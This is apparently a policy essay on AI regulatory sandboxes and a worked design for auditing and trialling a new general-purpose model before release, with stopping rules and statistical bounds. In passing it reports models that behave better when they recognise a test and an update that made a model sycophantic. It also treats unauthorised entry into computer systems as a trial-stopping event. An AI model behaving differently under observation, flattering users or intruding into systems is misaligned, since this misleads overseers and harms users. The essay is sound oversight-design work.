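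Companies that enter a sandbox have few agreed standards to test against. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026, only one of the European standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### The sandboxes already open

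Spain has gone furthest in the EU in setting up a sandbox. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that December the Spanish authority used the experience to write guidelines for other companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites a count from August 2025 in which Spain was the only member state with a working sandbox. Five others were building one, four had announced plans and 16 had announced nothing.

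*Unlocking innovation AI regulatory sandboxes across the EU* also lists Denmark's programme as operational. The Danish data protection authority runs it with the Agency for Digital Government. It focuses on data protection, and there are plans to add the AI Act. Whether it counts as a sandbox depends on how one defines the term. In some sandboxes a regulator gives legal advice and nobody tests a product, so the number of open sandboxes is a poor measure of how much testing takes place.

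On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on a non-binding recommendation with common principles for sandboxes in all industries. Under these principles, each country should set clear conditions on eligibility and liability, plan how a product will reach the market after testing, and have a procedure for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

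### Britain's live tests in finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks and other financial firms, opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. In 2025 it added AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use an AI application with real customers or in their operations. It planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each and began work with the first that October (FCA, 2025).

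The first group of firms in the FCA's live AI testing included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. They looked at how AI could give financial advice or help people deal with debt, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. The second group started in April 2026 and included Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS. Its tests cover help with investment choices, explanations of credit scores, AI agents that make payments, and checks for money laundering. Advai, which specialises in testing AI, supports the firms alongside the regulator (FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026)).

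The scheme has produced few public results so far. The second group's tests run until the end of 2026. The FCA has promised a report on good and poor practice by then, and plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The choice of participants will limit what the evaluation can show. They are volunteers, many of them large banks with compliance departments and reputations to protect, and a careless lender would be unlikely to apply.

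The scheme has one clear advantage over a general AI regulator, which is that the FCA already knows what bad financial advice looks like and can punish a bank that gives it. But it has no comparable power over the company that trained the model. If an assistant built on Larkfield's model told customers to borrow more than they could repay, the FCA could make the bank withdraw it, but the same fault might remain in a tutoring app or a hospital that used the model. Britain's AISI tests models and the FCA supervises applications, so they would have to share their findings with each other for those findings to be of much use.

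In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, a set of sandboxes in which it would relax particular rules for a limited time while companies tested products in areas such as health care, transport and professional services. Companies would need a licence, and breaking its terms could end the test and lead to a fine. The government said it would not relax protections such as those for safety, consumers and workers. If a trial went well, the government might make the rule change permanent.

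The Growth Lab would therefore test the rule as well as the product, which requires more evidence. By the calculation used for drug trials, a test with 500 users and no serious harm is still consistent with harm to about 0.6% of users, or 6,000 people in a million. The test would also be closely supervised, so good results might be due to supervision that would end once the rule was removed.

### Singapore's pairs of companies and testers

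In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it set up, began a pilot to find out how companies should test applications built on generative AI. They paired 17 organisations using such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked out which risks mattered for its application and how to test for them. The organisers published the lessons in May and opened a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July. *Global AI sandboxes overview* classes it as an innovation sandbox, which offers companies practical help, and contrasts it with regulatory sandboxes, which relax rules, like the one Texas has authorised.

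The organisers' first advice was to test what matters where the model will be used. General safety tests check, for instance, whether a model will explain how to make a weapon. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know whether the summary leaves out an allergy. A model can do very well on the first test and badly on the second, and only someone who knows how doctors use the notes would think to check for the allergy.

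Suitable test data rarely existed, so the participants had to create realistic, unusual and hostile cases, using both human effort and AI models. This is a problem for any rule that expects an outsider to arrive with a ready-made test. It also suggests that much of the work of testing an application comes before the first test is run, and that a hospital and a bank using the same model could share little of that work.

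The third lesson was that testers should examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. Many applications first search a collection of documents and then have the model write an answer from the results. If the answer is wrong, the search may have returned an out-of-date document, or the model may have misread the right one. These faults need different repairs, and only the second involves the model. Examining the steps does not require access to the model's weights, so a company can usually do it without the model developer's help.

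The last lesson was that testers who use one AI model to grade the answers of another have to check the grader against human judgement. They need automatic graders because people cannot read tens of thousands of answers. Suppose an application gives 10,000 answers and 400 are wrong. A grader that catches 90% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones would flag 360 wrong answers and 480 right ones. The application would appear to fail 8.4% of the time instead of 4%, and most of the flagged answers would be correct. Human reviewers who checked a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers could estimate both error rates and correct the total.

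These lessons are a good argument for testing applications as well as auditing models, since several of the faults that the pairs had to look for arise outside the model. The pilot is no substitute for a model audit, because testers of a customer-service tool would have no reason to find out whether the underlying model can break into a company network. The pilot was also voluntary, had no pass mark and did not measure whether the tested applications later did less harm than others.

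### What the evidence from finance measures

Because financial sandboxes are older than AI sandboxes, researchers know more about their effects. The best-known study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), examined young financial technology firms in the FCA's original sandbox. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital and were about 50% more likely to raise any. For example, if 10 in every 100 similar firms would have raised capital without the sandbox, about 15 would have done so after entering it.

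The FCA picked promising firms that might have found investors anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms would have been misleading. Because the firms entered the sandbox in successive groups, the economists could compare those already inside with similar firms that had not entered or would enter later. This removes much of the bias, though perhaps not all of it. The economists also found that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

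These benefits all go to the firms and their investors. The study did not measure whether customers lost less money or received better advice. A sandbox could raise investment by making products safer, making the law clearer or making risky products look respectable, and the funding figures don't show which of these happened. Cornelli and colleagues found signs that investors knew more about firms in the sandbox and worried less about the cost of regulation. That fits the first two explanations, but investors who relied too much on the FCA's choice of firms would behave in much the same way.

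The FCA's own 2017 review of the first year is more informative about safety. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group continued towards a wider launch. The review also describes safeguards that the regulator and the firms devised together. In some tests of automated financial advice, for example, a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations so that customers would not act on unsuitable advice. Such checks can reduce the risk to real customers during a trial, but they do not show how the software performed later without the adviser.

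Applications to the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox and a related advice service rose by 49% in a year, according to FCA (2026). This demand is weak evidence of public benefit, since firms would also like a sandbox that was too lenient.

### Deregulation and implied approval

Some critics see sandboxes as a quiet way to remove rules, and supporters sometimes describe them in similar terms. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission's proposal for the common principles "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification" and thinks it could help build a shared European culture of innovation. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes the law less stable.

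Defenders of sandboxes usually say that they add supervision to tests companies would otherwise run alone. This is mostly true of Articles 57 to 61. A company in an EU sandbox is exempt from fines, but it must still follow the rules and is liable for damage. This argument is weaker for the Growth Lab, whose purpose is to relax rules. There, the outcome depends on whether the government can show in advance what result would make it restore a rule, and whether anyone other than the companies and the sponsoring ministry judges the trial.

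Competition between sandboxes could also lower standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that countries will give their authorities different resources and that companies may choose the less strict authorities. A notified body would see little difference between an exit report from a lenient authority and one from a strict authority. Common rules from the Commission would help, but they would not solve a small authority's shortage of engineers.

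The other main criticism is that customers and investors may take admission to a sandbox as official approval. The political economists Brown and Piroska call this "riskwashing", meaning that a regulator makes a risky product look safe by associating with it. The funding study gives the concern some support, since investors responded to something about admission. A regulator can forbid companies to advertise their participation, but it can hardly stop the news from spreading when well-known banks such as Barclays and Lloyds take part.

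Defenders answer that some reassurance is deserved if the regulator really examined the product. That depends on its officials' purpose, and Article 57 tells them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". An official who has spent months helping a company through a trial will find it hard to write that the trial failed, much as TÜV's auditors played down the problems they recorded at PIP. The obvious remedy is to have one team advise the company and another judge the results. Publishing every exit report, with trade secrets removed, would also help, because readers could see that some companies had left a sandbox without a good result.

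## A worked design: an audit followed by a supervised trial

None of the arrangements described so far requires both an outside audit and a trial with real users before a general-purpose model goes on sale. To see whether the combination could work, suppose a law required both of Larkfield. The outline of this design comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a report on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The institute firmly recommends third-party audits before approval, but says only that regulators should consider testing in real-world conditions. Details below without a named source are hypothetical.

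### The entry audit

While Larkfield is still training the model, the regulator assigns the company an auditor and pays the fee from a levy on developers. The auditor examines the company and the model, then decides whether 10,000 people can safely use the model under supervision.

Larkfield also replays past conversations, a method described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The developer takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last answer from each and has the new model write another. Reviewers then count the bad answers. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release. Across several models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst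 errors were roughly tenfold.

Replay also helps with models that behave better when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, while models recognised some conventional tests almost every time.

Auditors can do something similar without the developer's data. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI found that its predictions were worst for technical tasks and AI agents, where use has changed most since people contributed to WildChat. Larkfield's auditor should therefore draw its own random sample from Larkfield's recent conversations, with names removed.

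Replay is cheap and exposes nobody to the new model's answers. But it can't show what people do after reading an answer, which is the main reason to run a trial as well.

### What the trial measures

Before a drug trial starts, the FDA and the drug company agree on its "endpoints", the outcomes it will measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests doing the same for AI. Larkfield's main hypothesis is that fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations will cause a serious event, such as a grave injury, a computer break-in or a loss above $100,000. Larkfield also predicts that users will act on wrong medical or financial advice no more often than users of its previous model, and will show no more signs of emotional dependence after four weeks.

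The last two predictions need a comparison group because some people will have accidents or lose money whichever model they use. A lottery therefore gives half the volunteers the new model and leaves the rest with the old one. Drug researchers have the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study, added a control group because about 16 of its 1,250 patients were expected to have liver problems anyway.

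A trial can miss a fault that nobody thought to measure. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI reported that its tests had generally looked good and that the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Larkfield's reviewers should therefore read some conversations at random, without a checklist, and a tester's unease should be enough to start an inquiry. User satisfaction would be a poor endpoint, since people may like an answer that harms them.

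### Who takes part

The trial fits into the eight weeks before Larkfield's planned launch.

| Weeks | Who uses the new model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody acts on its answers; it runs silently beside staff at the hospital group and the bank | Compare its answers with the staff's own work |
| 2 | 500 adult volunteers in the chat app | Find common faults and check that the logs and the off switch work |
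| 3–6 | 10,000 adults: 7,000 in the chat app and 1,000 each at the hospital group, the bank and some of the small software firms | Test the hypotheses |
| 7–8 | The same 10,000 | Continue while the regulator decides |

The silent first week follows medical practice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent testing for high-risk uses because it tests a model on real work without risk to patients. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) says that a successful silent run should not by itself justify live use. Each step needs criteria fixed in advance, named people in charge and a way to restore the previous version.

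Duke University's hospitals similarly introduced Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patients' records, in stages. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that 213 people used it for 6,641 tasks in the first phase, from September to December 2025. Cancer specialists, psychiatrists and other groups followed in 2026, and access spread partly by word of mouth. A safety trial needs a firm cap on the number of users, though letting access spread this way is sensible for improving a product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, not developers, administer tiered access.

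### What 300,000 conversations can show

If each of the 10,000 users has 30 conversations in weeks 3 to 6, the trial produces 300,000. Suppose none of them causes a serious event. The calculation used for drug trials then gives a 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance that a single conversation causes one. For *n* conversations, the bound is the value of *p* that solves this equation:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

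*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Drug safety specialists call this the "rule of three", and medical authors have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

For Larkfield the bound is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the model later handles a billion conversations a week, that rate would mean 10,000 serious events a week. If a trial with a million users and 30 million conversations also had no serious events, the bound would fall to 1 in 10 million, or 100 events a week. The true number could be zero in either case, but a trial of 10,000 users can't establish that, even if it has no serious events.

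The calculation assumes that the trial resembles later use, with the same model and similar people and tasks, and that somebody notices every serious event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "no events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If Larkfield detects only half of the serious events, the bound doubles to 1 in 50,000. Reviewers could estimate the detection rate by planting invented cases in the logs.

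The conversations must also be independent, which is doubtful when each user has 30. If a model harms only people with a rare mental illness, the bound depends on the number of users and is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 30,000 of 100 million users could be harmed. The rule also gives weaker bounds for smaller groups. The bank's 1,000 customers supply 30,000 conversations, so a clean result there only shows that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 conversations.

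The result depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the failure rate, and compares several definitions of failure. For one model, Gemma, answers that should have been refusals made up 14% of the total, so its failure rate depended greatly on whether these counted as failures. Larkfield therefore has to fix its definition of an event before it sees any data.

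Researchers can get more from the same conversations by asking a model each question many times. A question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one if asked a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often each question produced a bad answer and found that the highest rate rose predictably as they added questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. A week of heavy use, at a billion conversations, is over 3,000 times Larkfield's sample, so even this method would not reliably forecast its risk.

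### Consent and records

Larkfield's volunteers can give informed consent, and the hospital can ask patients for theirs before the model summarises their notes. Outsiders, such as people who receive emails that volunteers write with the model, are harder to ask. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) lists alternatives for such cases, including consent from a community, public notice and a waiver from an independent ethics committee. Community consent might work for a school, but email recipients have no common representative to give it.

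The ethics committee could waive consent for outsiders only where the risk is small. Larkfield would label its agents' messages and include an address for complaints, and a person would approve each message before it went to a stranger. Outsiders could also complain directly to the regulator.

In its replay study, OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had let it use their data to improve its models. Larkfield can do the same for routine review. But if the model recommends a dangerous dose, someone needs to find out whether the user took it. A separate trustee therefore keeps the list that links names to conversations, and contacts a user when the monitoring board asks. Reviewers record near misses as well as harm, because near misses are more common and may reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

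### The monitoring board and its stopping rules

The regulator appoints and pays a board that includes a statistician, a doctor, a security specialist and two members of the public. The board can order the trial to stop, whereas boards that oversee drug trials usually only recommend it. The design gives the board this power because OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue after an alarm. The board and Larkfield agree on the rules before the trial begins.

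| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The model enters a computer system without permission | All use stops at once |
| Somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, and a conversation may have contributed | The trial pauses while the board investigates |
| Wrong answers in one application exceed the agreed rate | That application stops and the others continue |
| Logging fails for more than four hours | The trial pauses until it works again |
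| The same fault causes a second serious event after a repair | The trial ends |
| Larkfield hides an event | The trial ends and the regulator refuses release |

Most of these responses are pauses because a single event is weak evidence against a model. Even if the true rate of serious events were 1 in a million conversations, a tenth of Larkfield's target, there would be a 26% chance of at least one in 300,000 conversations. If every event ended the trial, many good models would fail. A pause gives the board time to find out whether the model caused the harm.

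### Who pays for harm

Larkfield pays for any damage its model causes in the trial, even if the company was not careless, and carries insurance to cover that damage. The bank and the hospital pay for their own mistakes, such as ignoring a warning. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise wants the law to divide liability proportionately among the companies that build and use a model.

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the main stage would produce about three serious events. If each cost $1 million, the expected total would be $3 million, which an insurer could cover. A cyberattack that caused $1 billion in losses might exceed the policy's limit and bankrupt Larkfield, so insurance can't replace an audit that looks for such dangers.

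### Release, extension or refusal

At the end of week 6, the auditor and the board send their reports to an official at the regulator, who can release the model, extend the trial or refuse release. The official gives written reasons, and Larkfield can appeal.

If the trial has no serious events and good results on the other endpoints, Larkfield may release the model. One serious event would raise the 95% upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 63,000, which misses the target. Larkfield would then need about 474,000 conversations with no further event, 174,000 more than it has. Its volunteers would supply most of the extra conversations in weeks 7 and 8. The protocol has to allow for this extension from the start, because a second chance makes a bad model more likely to pass by luck.

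An extended trial may also involve repairs to the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could request more tests, stronger safeguards or further training when the evidence is insufficient. But a substantial repair produces a different model, and conversations with the old version may provide little evidence about the new one. The official would have to decide how many of those conversations still count.

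The regulator refuses approval only if the model has a serious fault that Larkfield can't repair, or if Larkfield has hidden evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that approval could at first depend on openness and exploratory evidence where there is no agreed safety standard yet. That would let regulators start sooner, but an early approval would mean only that Larkfield had investigated the risks and disclosed what it found.

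### Which updates reopen the decision

*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of medical AI, calls for procedures to control changes and for triggers that require new validation. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that developers document the changes they plan and that significant ones bring new checks. Larkfield and the regulator could agree on this list before release:

| Change | What Larkfield must do |
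|---|---|
| An urgent repair that only tightens a safeguard | Release it at once, tell the regulator within a day and repeat a sample of tests |
| A small change on the agreed list | Replay old conversations first and report the results |
| Further training that doubles the rate of any serious fault in replay, or clearly increases a dangerous ability | Pass a new audit of the affected areas and a short trial |
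| A new power, such as operating a user's computer, or a new group of users, such as children | Pass an audit and a trial of that feature |
| A new base model | Start again |

The third row sets the trigger at a doubling because replay estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5. A trigger set at a 20% rise would often respond to errors in the method. Larkfield must also compare each update with the version that passed the trial. Otherwise ten small updates, each acceptable compared with the one before, could produce a very different model without a new examination.

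Computing power would be a poor trigger by itself, because a little extra training can remove a safeguard while barely changing the total. The FRONTIER Act counts computing power used in later "substantial modification" towards its threshold for frontier models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. This helps to decide which developers the law covers.

### What the trial would miss

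The entry audit has to cover deliberate misuse, because few criminals would join a trial that checks identities and logs every conversation. Even a random sample of users would probably be too small to reveal it. If one user in 100,000 wants help with a serious cyberattack, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

The audit must also cover very rare catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 3% chance of appearing in 300,000. Replay has a similar limit, since OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophe did occur during the trial, it would be too late to prevent it. The auditor has to find out beforehand whether the model is capable of causing one, and should not let the trial begin if the safeguards look inadequate.

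The audit and the trial would both largely miss slow social effects. A four-week trial might reveal early signs of emotional dependence, but not whether pupils learn less over a school year. Larkfield could follow its volunteers for a year after release, but many in the comparison group would probably switch to the new model, making the groups harder to compare. Regulators would also need evidence from complaints and from long-term studies by independent researchers.

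A trial depends on being able to stop it, and nobody can withdraw published weights from people who have downloaded them. Those people can also remove the safeguards or train the model further. Good results from a trial of Larkfield's chat app would therefore be weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

The regulator should decide separately whether the developer may publish the model's weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise separates the approval of training, weight release and API access. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a period of observation with restricted access. The developer could publish the weights after that period, once the regulator was confident that the risks were manageable. During the period, auditors would try to retrain the model for harmful uses, as a criminal might. The delay would be a loss to researchers and small firms that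 need to run or modify the model themselves. It seems justified for a model with dangerous abilities, but not for one that adds little to what people can already download.

### Eight weeks or eight months

The trial fits Larkfield's schedule only if the audit finishes during training and nothing goes wrong. One pause could delay the launch by weeks. If Larkfield replaced its models every two months, it would always have a model in a trial.

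*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that such delays can kill people. It cites the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe, and estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. A new AI model could also help doctors or repair dangerous software. But the harm from an eight-week wait depends on how much better the new model is than the one people already have, and for many releases the difference is probably small. For a model with an unusual benefit, the regulator could open the trial first to the people who need it most.

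Provisional approval would reduce the cost by letting Larkfield start selling the model to a limited number of customers after week 8. The regulator would raise the cap as evidence accumulated. The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 worked a little like this, though without published criteria.

The rule of three can help set the caps. After a trial of *n* conversations with no serious events, the upper bound on their rate is 3/*n*, so a next stage ten times as large could cause up to about 30. If Larkfield jumped from 10,000 users to a million, it could cause up to about 300. Allowing 100,000 users for four weeks and then a million for another four would be safer. Larkfield would earn money throughout, but an established rival with no cap on its older model could win customers.

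Provisional approval also helps when the regulator misses a deadline. If the regulator had not decided by the end of week 8, Larkfield could expand to 100,000 users unless the board had paused the trial. The delay would then neither block the model indefinitely nor release it to everyone.

The caps must be easy to lower as well as raise. Once a million people rely on a model, the regulator will find it harder to take the model off the market, and Larkfield will have more money at stake. Larkfield should therefore keep its previous model running until the new one has full approval, so that customers have something to return to. This arrangement works for a model behind an API but not for one with published weights.
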